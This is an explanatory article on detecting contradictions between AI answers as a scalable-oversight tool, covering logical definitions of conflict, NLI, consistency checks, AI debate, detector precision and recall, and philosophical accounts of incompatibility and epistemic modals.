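# Detecting Contradictions Between AI Answers, and What Overseers Can Learn from Them

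## What is a contradiction between two AI answers, and why do overseers look for one?

Contradiction detection is the task of finding statements that cannot both be true. Logicians have studied contradiction since Aristotle, and in the 2000s language technologists began building software to find contradictions in news reports and other ordinary text. AI safety researchers now use contradiction detection to check the work of AI systems. Suppose a person asks an AI system when a certain bridge opened, and it answers 1931. The person asks again in a fresh conversation, and it answers 1934. The person doesn't know the date and cannot look it up, but they can tell that at least one answer is wrong because a bridge opens only once.

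This person is in an overseer's position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines scalable oversight roughly as the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. The overseer may be a person or a less capable model, and often cannot check an answer directly. Comparing two answers can be far easier. Somebody has to find the records to date the bridge, but the overseer only has to understand two short sentences to see that 1931 and 1934 do not fit together. The exact definition of a contradiction determines what the overseer may conclude from this mismatch.

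### The modal test

A claim is anything that is true or false. Let p be the claim that the bridge opened in 1931 and q the claim that it opened in 1934. The negation of p, written not-p, is true exactly when p is false. A possible situation is a complete way things might have been, with the meanings of words held fixed. One claim entails another when the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true.

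Whether two answers contradict each other can depend on what their words mean, so those meanings have to be held fixed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, point out that "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever the adjectives mean, while "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. Similarly, the grammar of the bridge answers doesn't rule out that both are true. To see the contradiction, a reader has to know that 1931 and 1934 are different years and that a bridge is first opened only once, and has to assume that both answers concern the same bridge.

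Under the modal test, two claims conflict when one entails the negation of the other. In classical logic, where every claim is either true or false in each situation and never both, the test has three equivalent forms: p entails not-q, q entails not-p, and no possible situation makes p and q both true. The proof shows that each form implies the next and that the last implies the first.

1. Suppose p entails not-q. Then q is false in every situation in which p is true, so no situation makes both true.
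2. Suppose no situation makes both true. Take any situation in which q is true. Since p is not true there, p is false and not-p is true. So q entails not-p.
3. Suppose q entails not-p. Take any situation in which p is true. There not-p is false, so q cannot be true, and not-q is true. So p entails not-q.

The relation is therefore symmetric, and an overseer can start from either answer. The equivalence has exceptions outside classical logic. *The Orthologic of Epistemic Modals* (Holliday and Mandelkern, 2022) gives up the second step for some claims containing "might". Overseers can also use symmetry to test any automatic detector, by swapping the two texts and checking whether the verdict changes. *Math Natural Language Inference* (De Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on language models from 2023 and 2024, using sentences about research mathematics. In 49 cases, about one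 in ten, the models judged a pair to be a contradiction in one order but not in the other.

The modal test is one definition among many. In *What is a Contradiction?*, Grim (2004) collected 19 definitions from the logical and philosophical literature and estimated that the distinctions among them yield about 240 senses of the word. Some definitions require the form "A and not A". Others define a contradiction as the act of asserting and denying the same thing. The philosopher Sybil Wolfram's definition is the closest to the modal test. She calls two statements inconsistent when they cannot both be true, meaning that the truth of one entails that the other is false.

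Grim also separates explicit contradictions, which are plain from the wording, from implicit ones, which appear only when someone works out what the statements imply. "It opened in 1931" and "it did not open in 1931" conflict explicitly. The two years conflict implicitly, because seeing the conflict takes one easy inference. Other implicit conflicts are much harder to find, and Grim notes that even for very simple formal systems there may be no general procedure for deciding whether a formula is implicitly contradictory. So the modal test defines a conflict but doesn't provide a method that always finds it.

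### Contradictories and contraries

Two claims can fail the modal test in two ways, and an overseer can learn different things from each. Contradictories cannot both be true or both be false, whereas contraries cannot both be true but can both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) traces the distinction to Aristotle and illustrates contraries with a dog, which cannot be both black and white but may be neither.

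The answers "it opened in 1931" and "it opened in 1934" are contraries, meaning that they cannot both be true but can both be false, as they would be if the bridge opened in 1933. The contradictory of "it opened in 1931" is "it did not open in 1931", which is true if the bridge opened in any other year or never opened. The modal test covers both relations, because each contrary entails the negation of the other. If the bridge opened in 1934, for example, it did not open in 1931. The reverse does not hold, since a bridge that did not open in 1931 need not have opened in 1934. *Cathoristic logic* (2014), following the philosopher Robert Brandom, describes the contradictory as the "minimal contrary", the one that all the others entail.

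The overseer can conclude from this conflict only that 1931 and 1934 are not both right. Both could be wrong, so good evidence against 1934 would not establish 1931. If the system had instead answered "Did the bridge open in 1931?" with "yes" once and "no" another time, the answers would have been contradictories, and the overseer would have known that exactly one was wrong, though not which. An overseer who can choose the questions can therefore control how much a conflict reveals.

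### Strict and loose definitions

People who build contradiction detectors have often found the modal test too demanding. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) gives the strict definition, that no possible world makes both sentences true, but adopts a looser one, that the sentences are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". The paper's example is the pair "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally". Each might have sold the other a boat, so the pair is consistent under the modal test, but most readers who saw both sentences in accounts of one sale would think somebody had made a mistake. De Marneffe and colleagues wanted software that would draw attention to such discrepancies.

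Similarly, "the bridge opened in 1931" and "the first car crossed the bridge in 1934" can both be true if the bridge carried only trains for its first three years. Under the loose definition, the pair may well still count as a contradiction.

Under the loose definition, a contradiction does not prove that either claim is false. If ε is the probability that both claims are true, then the probability that at least one is false is 1 − ε. The strict definition requires ε to be zero, so an error is certain. The loose definition requires only that ε be small, so an overseer who treats a flag as proof will occasionally reject two true answers.

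Current papers use the label "contradiction" for both definitions. Annotators for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had to mark a contradiction when the second text was "definitely false" given the first. The rules for Hebrew sentences in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) are equally strict, requiring that the second text be false and that "both cannot hold". By contrast, *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) prompts a language model to report a contradiction when the second text is "most likely false given the premise".

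That last wording is looser than de Marneffe and colleagues' definition and, unlike the modal test, it isn't symmetric. If the premise is "the bridge opened in 1931" and the second text is "the bridge opened on 1 January 1931", the exact date is most likely false given only the premise, so the correct label under the prompt's literal wording is "contradiction". If the order is reversed, the exact date entails the year. No sensible annotator would see a conflict between the two texts, but the example shows how far the verdict can depend on a phrase in the instructions. Before relying on a detector, an overseer needs to know which definition its makers used.

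### How overseers use conflicts

Conflicting answers expose an error even when the overseer doesn't know the correct answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts the statement that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and also accepts the statement that it is larger. The model has made a mistake, whichever number is larger. But a model that rejects the first statement and accepts the second is wrong without contradicting itself. Likewise, if a bridge opened in 1933 and the system answers 1931 every time, the overseer will see no conflict. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of truth than conflict is of error. Three lines of research use conflicts between answers to detect errors.

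Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the premise is "the bridge opened in 1931", then "the bridge opened before 1940" is an entailment, "the bridge opened in 1934" is a contradiction, and "the bridge carries a railway" is neutral. Arkoudas and Batzoglou date the task to a 2005 research competition that tested only whether one text entailed another. The three labels were introduced in 2008, and two large collections of examples, SNLI and MNLI, later made them standard. Human annotators decide the correct labels, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou call "entailment by democracy", so the labels reflect what people typically infer, including their typical mistakes. Annotators also generally assume that both texts describe the same thing. An overseer can use NLI as one component of a larger check.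 For instance, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) has a language model argue about a claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and uses an NLI model to estimate the probability that the two arguments contradict each other.

When questions are related, their true answers must satisfy some logical relation, and a consistency check looks for cases where a system's answers do not. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give this general form in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. For example, an overseer might ask for the year a bridge opened and, separately, for its age on its anniversary in 2000. The two numbers must add up to 2000, so 1931 and 66 cannot both be right. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a system that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must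 give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure shows that one of the forecasts is wrong, "but we cannot know which one". The simplest check repeats a single question. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), a judge model compares several further answers with an initial one and is told to ignore whether any of them is correct. The system withholds the initial answer if fewer than half of the others agree with it.

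In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge who may know less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which both systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a motive to expose the other's errors. Suppose one system says a bridge opened in 1931, the other says 1934, and the judge knows nothing about bridges. The defender of 1931 produces a newspaper from 1932 that reports a traffic jam on the bridge. The judge can understand this evidence, and unless the other side can explain it away, the judge has good reason to reject 1934. The hope is that strong debaters will reduce a question the judge cannot answer to one that the judge can. This depends on the paper's central claim that, in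 this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether that claim holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

The evidence so far on whether debate helps judges is mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, staged debates between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. They did not improve under consultancy, a comparison condition in which a single AI system argued for one answer. Weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some did worse. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a variant in which one model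 proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and another may criticise it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections rather than simply accepting them.

### Over-flags and misses

All these uses depend on a person or program recognising conflicts correctly, and the standard here is genuine conflict. Two answers genuinely conflict if, when each is read as its author intended, accepting one is a reason to reject the other, as with the bridge dates. Over-flagging means reporting a conflict where there is no genuine one, which leads the overseer to waste time on an inquiry or reject a good answer. Missing means failing to report a genuine conflict, which lets through an error the overseer could have caught.

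Two numbers measure these failures. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so over-flags lower it. Recall is the share of genuine conflicts that the detector flags, so misses lower it. A detector can do well on one and badly on the other. De Paiva and colleagues gave ten language models 279 pairs of mathematical sentences, 93 of them contradictions. Meta's Llama 3 had a recall of 96.8 percent and a precision of 70.9 percent, which works out to 90 correct flags, 37 over-flags and 3 misses. Its predecessor, Llama 2, had a recall of 61.3 percent and a precision of 90.5 percent, or 57 correct flags, 6 over-flags and 36 misses. Both models are now old, but other detectors face the same trade-off between the two errors.

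Precision also depends on how common conflicts are. A third of the pairs in that collection were contradictions by design. De Marneffe and colleagues found only 9 to 20 percent in six existing sets of sentence pairs, and an overseer who compares thousands of routine answers may find an even smaller share. If one pair in a hundred were a conflict and Llama 3 made errors at the same rates, it would flag about 97 of the 100 conflicts in 10,000 pairs, along with about 1,970 pairs that did not conflict. Recall would be as high as before, but precision would be under 5 percent.

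Fluri and colleagues mainly prioritized precision. They used rules that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error, and accepted that they would find fewer errors. They add that a checker could relax the rules to find more possible errors, provided that a human then reviews them.

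## When does a test based on entailment flag a conflict that is not there?

A detector that applied the modal test perfectly would still flag conflicts that are not there. Suppose an AI system answers one question with "three plus five is seven" and another with "it rained in Lisbon on Monday". The sum is wrong and the weather report may be right, but nobody would see a conflict between them. They conflict under the modal test because the sum cannot be true, so the two answers cannot both be true. This error comes from the test's definition of conflict, unlike the false flags a detector raises when it misreads answers about two different bridges as being about one.

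### Impossible claims

A claim is impossible if it is false in every possible situation. "Three plus five is seven" is impossible because three plus five is eight in every situation. Let p be an impossible claim and q any claim.

1. By definition, p entails not-q unless there is a possible situation in which p is true and not-q is false.
2. There is no possible situation in which p is true, so there is none in which p is true and not-q is false.
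3. So p entails not-q, and p and q conflict under the modal test.

A wrong sum is not true in any possible case, so there is no case in which the sum is true and some other statement is false. The sum therefore entails every statement, including both that it rained and that it did not rain. Logicians call this kind of entailment vacuous, because it holds only for lack of cases to check.

The two answers indeed cannot both be true, but only because the sum is impossible on its own. Accepting the sum gives nobody a reason to reject the report of rain, so the answers do not genuinely conflict. An overseer who cannot check the sum ends up suspecting a sound weather report. These misleading flags multiply as the number of answers grows. If a system gives 100 answers on unrelated subjects and one is impossible, the modal test flags 99 of the 4,950 pairs. If ten are impossible, it flags 945.

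Every wrong answer in arithmetic and every false theorem is impossible in this sense, but some impossible claims lie outside mathematics. Plebani, Rosella and Saitta (2022), in *Truthmakers, Incompatibility, and Modality*, give the example of Hesperus being different from Phosphorus. Astronomers had to discover that these are two old names for the planet Venus, but the claim is still impossible because a planet cannot be different from itself.

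Long answers can cause the same problem. Suppose a history of a bridge gives its opening year as 1931 on the first page and describes it as five years old in 1934 on the third. A detector might treat the history as one long claim, with all its sentences joined by "and". No possible situation makes that claim true, so the detector will flag a conflict with every other answer, including a correct answer about the bridge, the weather report from Lisbon, and even an identical copy of the history. A single inconsistency is enough to cause this, and longer answers have more chances to contain one.

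### Sentences that are false without sounding contradictory

People don't hear a contradiction in every impossible claim. Feinmann (2023), in *Contradictoriness*, distinguishes contradiction, a theoretical notion, from contradictoriness, the observable fact that some sentences feel contradictory. He judges "Bachelors have wives" simply false, but "Bachelors have wives and aren't married" contradictory. Both sentences are false in every possible situation, so impossibility cannot explain the difference.

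A sceptic might doubt that the first sentence is impossible. Feinmann replies that "Imagine if dogs didn't bark" is a reasonable request, while "Imagine if bachelors had wives" makes no sense. He adds that "Are bachelors young married men?" could be a very easy quiz question, but "Are bachelors single married men?" would be incoherent as a question.

His other example is a problem for any test based only on when sentences are true. He asks the reader to imagine a conversation in which everyone knows that Tajiff is a Cuban city. "Benjamin is in Tajiff, and he isn't in Cuba" then sounds contradictory, while "Benjamin is in Tajiff, and Tajiff isn't in Cuba" sounds merely false. The two sentences are true in the same situations, those in which Benjamin is in Tajiff and Tajiff is outside Cuba, so the modal test has to treat them alike.

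According to Feinmann, a contradictory sentence requires one thing to fit two descriptions that it cannot fit together. He calls the requirement that one thing fit both "predicate connection". To test for it, a reader blanks out two descriptions and asks whether the remaining words guarantee that a single thing fits both, whatever goes into the blanks. "Benjamin ___, and he ___" does guarantee this. The missing descriptions were "is in Tajiff" and "isn't in Cuba", which nobody can fit at once given what the speakers know, so the sentence sounds contradictory. No single thing has to fit both blanks in "Benjamin ___, and Tajiff ___", which is about a man and a city. In the bachelors example, Feinmann treats "bachelors" as the name of a kind, so "have wives" has no second description to conflict with until someone adds "aren't married".

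More exactly, let C be the set of situations that fit what the speakers take for granted, and let S(P, Q) be the sentence with its two descriptions replaced by the variables P and Q. In the simplest case, the descriptions are connected when two conditions hold:

- Some choice of P and Q makes S(P, Q) true in at least one situation in C.
- For every choice of P and Q, and every situation in C that makes S(P, Q) true, there is something in that situation that is both P and Q.

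The sentence is contradictory if its two descriptions are connected and nothing in any situation in C fits both. The full definition also covers sentences with three or more descriptions and sentences that require something to fail a description, such as "John is neither married nor unmarried".

Feinmann judged single sentences, but an overseer can apply the same idea to two answers by joining them with "and". "Three plus five is seven, and it rained in Lisbon" doesn't describe one thing in two ways, so the test finds no conflict. "The sum is seven, and the sum is nine" describes one number as both seven and nine, which is impossible, so the test finds a conflict. Both verdicts are right, even though three plus five can't be seven or nine.

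One gap in the account again comes from vacuity. If a sentence begins "Paris is in Norway, and", no situation in C makes it true, so it would meet the second condition automatically. The first condition prevents that, but it also stops the account from recognising the obvious contradiction in "Paris is in Norway, and Mary is pregnant and she isn't". Feinmann suggests that listeners pretend the false part is compatible with what they know, and admits that building pretence into the definition is a serious formal challenge. The account also misses "John killed George, but George didn't die", because "John killed" is not a unit in the standard grammar he assumes. His examples are persuasive, but the judgements of what sounds contradictory are his own, and a survey might find more disagreement.

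### Counting only claims that are possible

An obvious repair to the modal test is to also require that each claim be possible. Two claims would then conflict only if each could be true but they could not both be true together. The wrong sum would no longer conflict with the weather report, because the sum could not be true.

Suppose we ask the system twice for three plus five, and it answers "the sum is seven" and "the sum is nine". The sum is eight, so both answers are impossible, and the repaired test reports no conflict. The test has missed a real conflict, because anyone who accepts seven has good reason to reject nine.

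The repaired test can never find a conflict between two mathematical answers. A mathematical claim is true either in every possible situation or in none, so if two such claims are both possible, both are true in every situation and they cannot conflict. The test therefore also misses the conflict between "the sum is eight" and "the sum is nine", where one answer is right. Requiring only one of the two claims to be possible would catch that conflict, but the test would again flag the weather report.

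The repair is also hard to use, because an overseer must first know whether "the sum is seven" is possible. That amounts to knowing whether it is correct, and an overseer who knew that would not need to compare answers.

The repaired test also does not help with long answers if the detector still tests each as a single claim. The bridge history is impossible as a whole, so the test ignores it even when it describes a steel bridge and another answer describes a timber one. Splitting the answers into separate claims works better here, but testing those claims two at a time would still miss some conflicts. In Feinmann's example "John married Jane, then he married Paula, but he married just once", any two of the three parts are compatible. A detector could instead search for minimal groups, which are sets of claims that cannot all be true together, although the claims in any smaller subset can.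 Two answers would conflict if some minimal group needed claims from both. The steel and timber claims form such a group. The two dates in the history also form a minimal group, but it lies inside a single answer and does not involve Lisbon. Arithmetic remains a problem because "the sum is seven" cannot be true even alone. That claim is already a minimal group by itself, so it cannot form a larger minimal group with "the sum is nine".

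### Adding impossible worlds

If the content of a claim is the set of possible situations that make it true, then all impossible claims have the same content, the empty set. "The sum is seven" and "the sum is nine" therefore have the same content when neither can be true. Jago, in *Are Impossible Worlds Trivial?*, describes this as a general weakness of theories that identify contents with sets of possible worlds, and discusses the common remedy of adding impossible worlds, which represent ways things could not have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* explains the motivation for adding them, which is that people can conceive, describe and sometimes even believe impossibilities.

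When the test includes impossible worlds, two claims conflict if no world, possible or impossible, makes both true. In some impossible world, three plus five is seven and it is raining in Lisbon, so those two claims no longer conflict. Whether "three plus five is seven" conflicts with "three plus five is nine" depends on which impossible worlds the theory includes. If it includes all of them, no two claims conflict, because in some world the sum is both seven and nine, and in another the bridge both did and did not open in 1931. The theorist therefore has to exclude worlds in which one sum has two values. But that requires already having decided that seven and nine are incompatible, which is what the test was meant to determine.

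The bridge history makes the difficulty worse. In any world where the whole history is true, both of its clashing dates are true. If the theory includes such worlds, a detector cannot find the same clash when the two dates come from separate answers. If it excludes them, the history is true in no world and again conflicts with everything. Jago also reports complaints that impossible worlds are metaphysically obscure and that using them makes a theory of content trivial.

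Philosophers have a parallel dispute over conditionals with an impossible "if" clause, such as "if three plus five were seven, it would not have rained in Lisbon". Berto and colleagues, in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, call philosophers vacuists if they think every such conditional is true. Nonvacuists think some are false. Timothy Williamson defends vacuism, so not every expert regards these vacuous truths as errors to fix. But an overseer can accept that the conditional is true and still deny that the wrong sum is evidence against rain.

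### Taking incompatibility as basic

Other philosophers begin with incompatibility and use it to explain negation. Berto (2015), in *A Modality Called 'Negation'*, argues that people and animals notice that some things rule out others before they have any use for the word "not". He borrows an example from the philosopher Huw Price, in which two people speak a language without negation. One says that Fred is in the kitchen, and the other objects that Fred is in the garden. The first replies "I see" and heads for the kitchen anyway. The second speaker needs a way to say that Fred can't be in both places.

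In Berto's definition, not-A is true at a world x exactly when A is not true at any world compatible with x. A "world" here can be a database or a set of beliefs. If every world is compatible with itself, A and not-A can never both be true at the same world, because the truth of not-A at x rules out A at x. "A and not-A" then entails everything vacuously, since there is no world where it is true and some other claim is not. But if x is incompatible with itself, it can contain A and not-A without containing every other claim.

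Berto considers it controversial whether to allow worlds that undermine themselves, but he notes that inconsistent databases are a reason to allow them. In *Models for Compatibility*, Restall argues for including inconsistent situations and distinguishing them from one another. An overseer has good reason to do the same, since AI answers are bodies of information and some are inconsistent. The bridge history would be an inconsistent body of information, but it would entail nothing about Lisbon.

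The philosopher Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics allows a more detailed treatment. A state is whatever makes a sentence true, as the presence of rain makes "it is raining" true. States can have parts, and the fusion of two states is the smallest state that contains both. Fine's work suggests that two states are incompatible when their fusion is impossible. Plebani and colleagues object that this definition also flags conflicts that are not there. Fusing the presence of rain with its absence gives an impossible state, and adding the presence of wind leaves it impossible. By Fine's definition, the rain-and-no-rain state is therefore incompatible with wind, although neither rain nor its absence excludes wind.

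Plebani and colleagues therefore leave incompatibility undefined and distinguish two forms of it. Two states are exactly incompatible when each is wholly relevant to excluding the other, such as a ball's being red and its being blue. Two states s and t are inexactly incompatible when some part s′ of s is exactly incompatible with some part t′ of t, written s′ ⊥ t′. A ball's being oval and red is only inexactly incompatible with its being oval and blue, because the shape is irrelevant to the conflict. A state can be impossible because two of its parts conflict and still be compatible with a state that neither part excludes.

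This gives the right result for the bridge history, which conflicts with an answer that dates the opening to 1934 but not with the weather report. The history also conflicts with an answer that gives 1931, because a bridge that was five years old in 1934 opened in about 1929. An overseer can trace that flag to a specific sentence in the history. In arithmetic, a sum being seven is exactly incompatible with it being nine, and neither excludes rain.

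The theory explains how conflicts between whole answers arise from conflicts between their parts, but it does not determine which parts exclude which, so somebody has to supply the list of exact incompatibilities. Somebody also has to divide each answer into parts. This is easy for an answer about a coloured ball, but it is unclear what the parts of a ten-page mathematical proof would be.

### Commitment and entitlement

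The philosophers Robert Brandom and, more recently, Ryan Simonelli explain incompatibility through the rules of conversation. A speaker who makes a claim is committed to it, and is entitled to it if they have adequate grounds. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. A system committed to seven has lost its entitlement to nine but may still report rain. A system that wrote the bridge history cannot be entitled to both of its dates, but can be entitled to an unrelated claim. This is close to the idea of genuine conflict. The account's weakness is that somebody must judge what a speaker is entitled to say, and attempts to replace those judgements with exact rules have had problems.

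Brandom's formal version, in his 2008 book *Between Saying and Doing*, begins with a list of incoherent sets of sentences. Two sets are incompatible when combining them produces an incoherent set. Brandom uses sets because three claims can be incoherent together even when any two of them are coherent, as with John's marriages. Fermüller and Hafner explain in *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics* that he also adopts an axiom called Persistence, which makes every set that contains an incoherent set incoherent too. This brings back the original problem. If "three plus five is seven" is incoherent alone, then adding "it rained in Lisbon" produces another incoherent set, so the two claims count as incompatible.

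Fermüller and Hafner identify a further over-flag that involves no impossible claims. Their example is a language with just two sentences, "it is raining in Vienna" and "it is raining in New York", and no incoherent sets, so nothing is incompatible with either sentence. In Brandom's system, one sentence entails another when everything incompatible with the second is also incompatible with the first, so rain in New York vacuously entails rain in Vienna. If we add "it is not raining in Vienna", Brandom's rule for negation can't determine whether the new sentence is incompatible with rain in New York, because the rule reduces to the circular condition that they are incompatible if and only if they are incompatible. Brandom settles the question by requiring the old entailments to survive when the language grows. Rain in New York must therefore still entail rain in Vienna, so it must be incompatible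 with everything that is incompatible with rain in Vienna, which now includes "it is not raining in Vienna". The system then has to report a conflict between dry weather in Vienna and rain in New York.

Dropping the requirement avoids this result, but it also gives up a property Brandom had claimed as a strength of his theory, that the incompatibilities of complex sentences follow from those of simpler ones. Fermüller and Hafner instead propose a game in which one player gives reasons for a claim and the other questions them. This model stays closer to the idea of commitment and entitlement. But the player who gives reasons also succeeds once an absurdity appears among them, so inconsistent reasons still support any claim.

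### Do real checkers draw vacuous conclusions?

A defender of the modal test can reply that this problem is only theoretical, because real checkers flag only the conflicts that a sensible reader would find. A person who compares a wrong sum with a weather report does not reason that impossible claims entail everything, and a language model asked whether the two contradict each other would normally answer no.

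That describes many checkers, but some translate text into formal logic and search for a proof of a contradiction. Suppose one of these finds in the bridge history that the bridge opened in 1931, and calculates from the bridge's age that it did not. From the first statement it can infer "the bridge opened in 1931 or it did not rain in Lisbon". Since it also has the statement that the bridge did not open in 1931, it can then infer "it did not rain in Lisbon". Both steps follow standard rules of classical logic, and a prover may well combine them.

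A checker that reasons in ordinary language can also find a conflict between a false sum and an unrelated claim. Given "three plus five is seven", it may use the fact that three plus five is eight to infer that seven equals eight. Subtracting seven from both sides gives zero equals one, so if one millimetre of rain fell in Lisbon, none did. Each step is valid, though the result looks absurd, and a checker needs the same kind of subtraction to compare a bridge's age with its opening date. A checker that rejects this inference is applying some standard of relevance that the modal test does not contain.

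So the defender's reply defends the checkers but weakens the definition. Two checkers can follow the modal test, make no logical mistake and still disagree about a pair because one of them stopped reasoning earlier. A developer who scored them strictly by the test would have to count not flagging the pair about the sum and the rain as a miss. Developers who use human labels avoid that absurd result, but their error rates then measure agreement with the annotators' sense of relevance.

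An overseer can catch some false flags by asking a checker for its reasoning as well as its verdict. If the argument still reaches a contradiction after the overseer deletes one answer, that answer wasn't needed, and the flag shows only that the other answer is faulty. The derivation about rainfall fails this check because it had already derived zero equals one from the sum before it mentioned Lisbon. An argument that one sum cannot be both seven and nine passes, even if the overseer doesn't know that the sum is eight. But the check tests a single argument, and there can be several for the same pair of answers. A checker that noticed that three plus five is eight could refute seven without using nine, and its flag on the same two answers would fail.

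## When does a test based on entailment miss a real conflict?

Suppose an AI system answers one question with "it is raining in Lisbon" and another, from the same weather data, with "it might not be raining in Lisbon". An overseer would want to know about this pair, because one answer withdraws the assurance the other gives. But the modal test finds no conflict, since neither answer entails the negation of the other.

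"It might not be raining" doesn't entail "it is not raining", because someone unsure of the weather can accept the first without accepting the second. In the other direction, "it is raining" would have to entail "it must be raining", which is the negation of "it might not be raining". Holliday and Mandelkern show that it does not, using the example of a coin just flipped out of sight. The probability that it landed heads is about a half, but the probability that it must have landed heads is close to zero. A claim is never more probable than what it entails, so "it landed heads" does not entail "it must have landed heads".

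Linguists call "might" and "must" epistemic modals when they express what someone's information leaves open. AI systems hedge often, so an overseer will see many pairs like this one.

### Compatible answers that cannot both be true

"It's raining, but it might not be" sounds like a contradiction. But it could just be odd to say, like "it's raining, but I don't know it", which may well be true although nobody is in a position to assert it. Holliday and Mandelkern separate these explanations by placing the sentences inside longer ones. "Suppose Sue is the winner but I don't know it" is a reasonable request, but "Suppose Sue is the winner but she might not be" is as bad as asking someone to suppose that she both is and isn't the winner. The same contrast appears after "if" and "either".

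An overseer usually compares separate answers rather than two claims joined by "but" in one sentence. The claims still sound odd together when they are separated. For example, it sounds wrong to report that Liam believes Sue is the winner and then, in a new sentence, that he also believes she might not be. Holliday and Mandelkern acknowledge that this evidence is less direct. If we accept it, classical logic leads to a problem in three steps.

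1. "It is raining" and "it might not be raining" cannot both be true.
2. If two claims cannot both be true, each entails the negation of the other.
3. So "it might not be raining" entails "it is not raining".

The conclusion is absurd because it turns every expression of doubt into a denial. In *Compatibility, compossibility, and epistemic modality*, Holliday and Mandelkern keep step 1 and reject step 2. They call two claims compatible when neither entails the negation of the other, and compossible when both can be true together. In classical logic these relations are equivalent, but the answers about rain are compatible and not compossible. The modal test checks for incompatibility, so it misses the conflict. A test of whether both answers could be true together would find it.

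Step 2 assumes that possible situations are complete, meaning that any claim not true in a situation is false there. Holliday and Mandelkern replace complete situations with partial possibilities, which can leave a claim unsettled. Their simplest model has five possibilities in a row, each compatible only with itself and its immediate neighbours. The table applies the model to rain. A dash means only that the claim is not true at that possibility.

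| Claim | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It must be raining | true | – | – | – | – |
| It is raining | true | true | – | – | – |
| It might not be raining | – | – | true | true | true |
| It is not raining | – | – | – | true | true |

Negation follows Berto's definition, so not-p is true at a possibility only if p is true at no possibility compatible with it. "It is not raining" fails at x3 because x3 is compatible with x2, where it is raining. "It might not be raining" is the negation of "it must be raining". Since "it must be raining" is true only at x1, "it might not be raining" fails at x1 and at x2, which is compatible with x1, and holds everywhere else.

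"It is raining" and "it might not be raining" are never true in the same column, so they are not compossible. But at x3, "it might not be raining" is true and "it is not raining" is not true, so the first doesn't entail the second, and the absurd conclusion no longer follows.

The two rows differ because of a general requirement that anything true at some possibility be certain at some possibility. Suppose "it is raining and it might not be" were true at some possibility. Then at some possibility both parts of the sentence would be certain. "It must be raining" would be true there, and so would its negation, "it might not be raining". No possibility makes both a claim and its negation true, so the original sentence is true at no possibility.

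Some familiar rules of inference fail under this approach. In an example from Holliday and Mandelkern, someone grants that Otto either is inside or must be outside, adds that he might be inside, and concludes that he is inside. The argument is valid in classical logic because "he might be inside" rules out "he must be outside", but being unsure where Otto is doesn't show that he is inside. A checker that uses classical rules to search for contradictions could therefore draw false conclusions from hedged text.

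Classical reasoning is safe in their system as long as every claim has the same epistemic level, meaning the same depth of "might" and "must". The modal test can still compare two unhedged answers, or "it might be raining" with "it must be dry". It becomes unreliable when only one answer is hedged.

### What the speaker knows

Contextualists reject step 1 instead. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets out the standard reading, on which "it might be raining" is true when it is raining in at least one possible world compatible with the relevant information. If the relevant information is the speaker's own, "it might not be raining" means roughly "for all I know, it is not raining". That can be true even when it is raining, so both answers about Lisbon can be true.

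*Asserting Epistemic Modals* (Rudin, 2022) defends this reading and locates the conflict in the act of asserting. A speaker who asserts "it is raining" presents themselves as knowing it, so a system that gives both answers presents itself as both knowing and not knowing that it is raining. This explanation is useful to an overseer. If both answers drew on the same data, the system has misreported what its data support. If only one of them drew on a rain gauge, there may be nothing wrong with either.

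The account has more difficulty with "Suppose Sue is the winner but she might not be", where nobody asserts that Sue won. *The Dynamics of Disagreement and Contradiction* (Skeels, 2023) describes a solution that Mandelkern proposed earlier, in which each half of an "and" sentence restricts the information that "might" draws on in the other half. The joined sentence is therefore contradictory, although the separate claims are consistent. A detector built on this theory could give different verdicts depending on whether it processes the two answers separately or joins them with "and".

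Contextualists must also explain how people can reject a hedged claim that fit the speaker's evidence. *Would you believe that von Fintel & Gillies might be wrong?* gives an example from von Fintel and Gillies (2011) in which Alex is helping Billy find her keys and suggests that they might be in the car. Billy replies, "No, I still had them when we came into the house." Alex was entitled only to make a claim about Alex's own evidence, but Billy responds as if Alex had made a stronger one.

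Replying "no" to a statement need not mean that the statement is false. In *Modal disagreements*, Khoo tested the difference between rejecting a statement and calling it false with 60 people and a story about Fat Tony, a mobster who fakes his own death. An investigator who has seen the planted evidence says that Fat Tony might be dead, but participants knew he was alive. Some rated whether they would reply "No, Fat Tony is alive", with a mean of 5.03 on a seven-point scale. Others rated whether the investigator's statement was false, with a mean of 2.42. When the story contained a plain mistake about where a colleague was, the means were 5.60 for rejecting the statement and 6.10 for calling it false.

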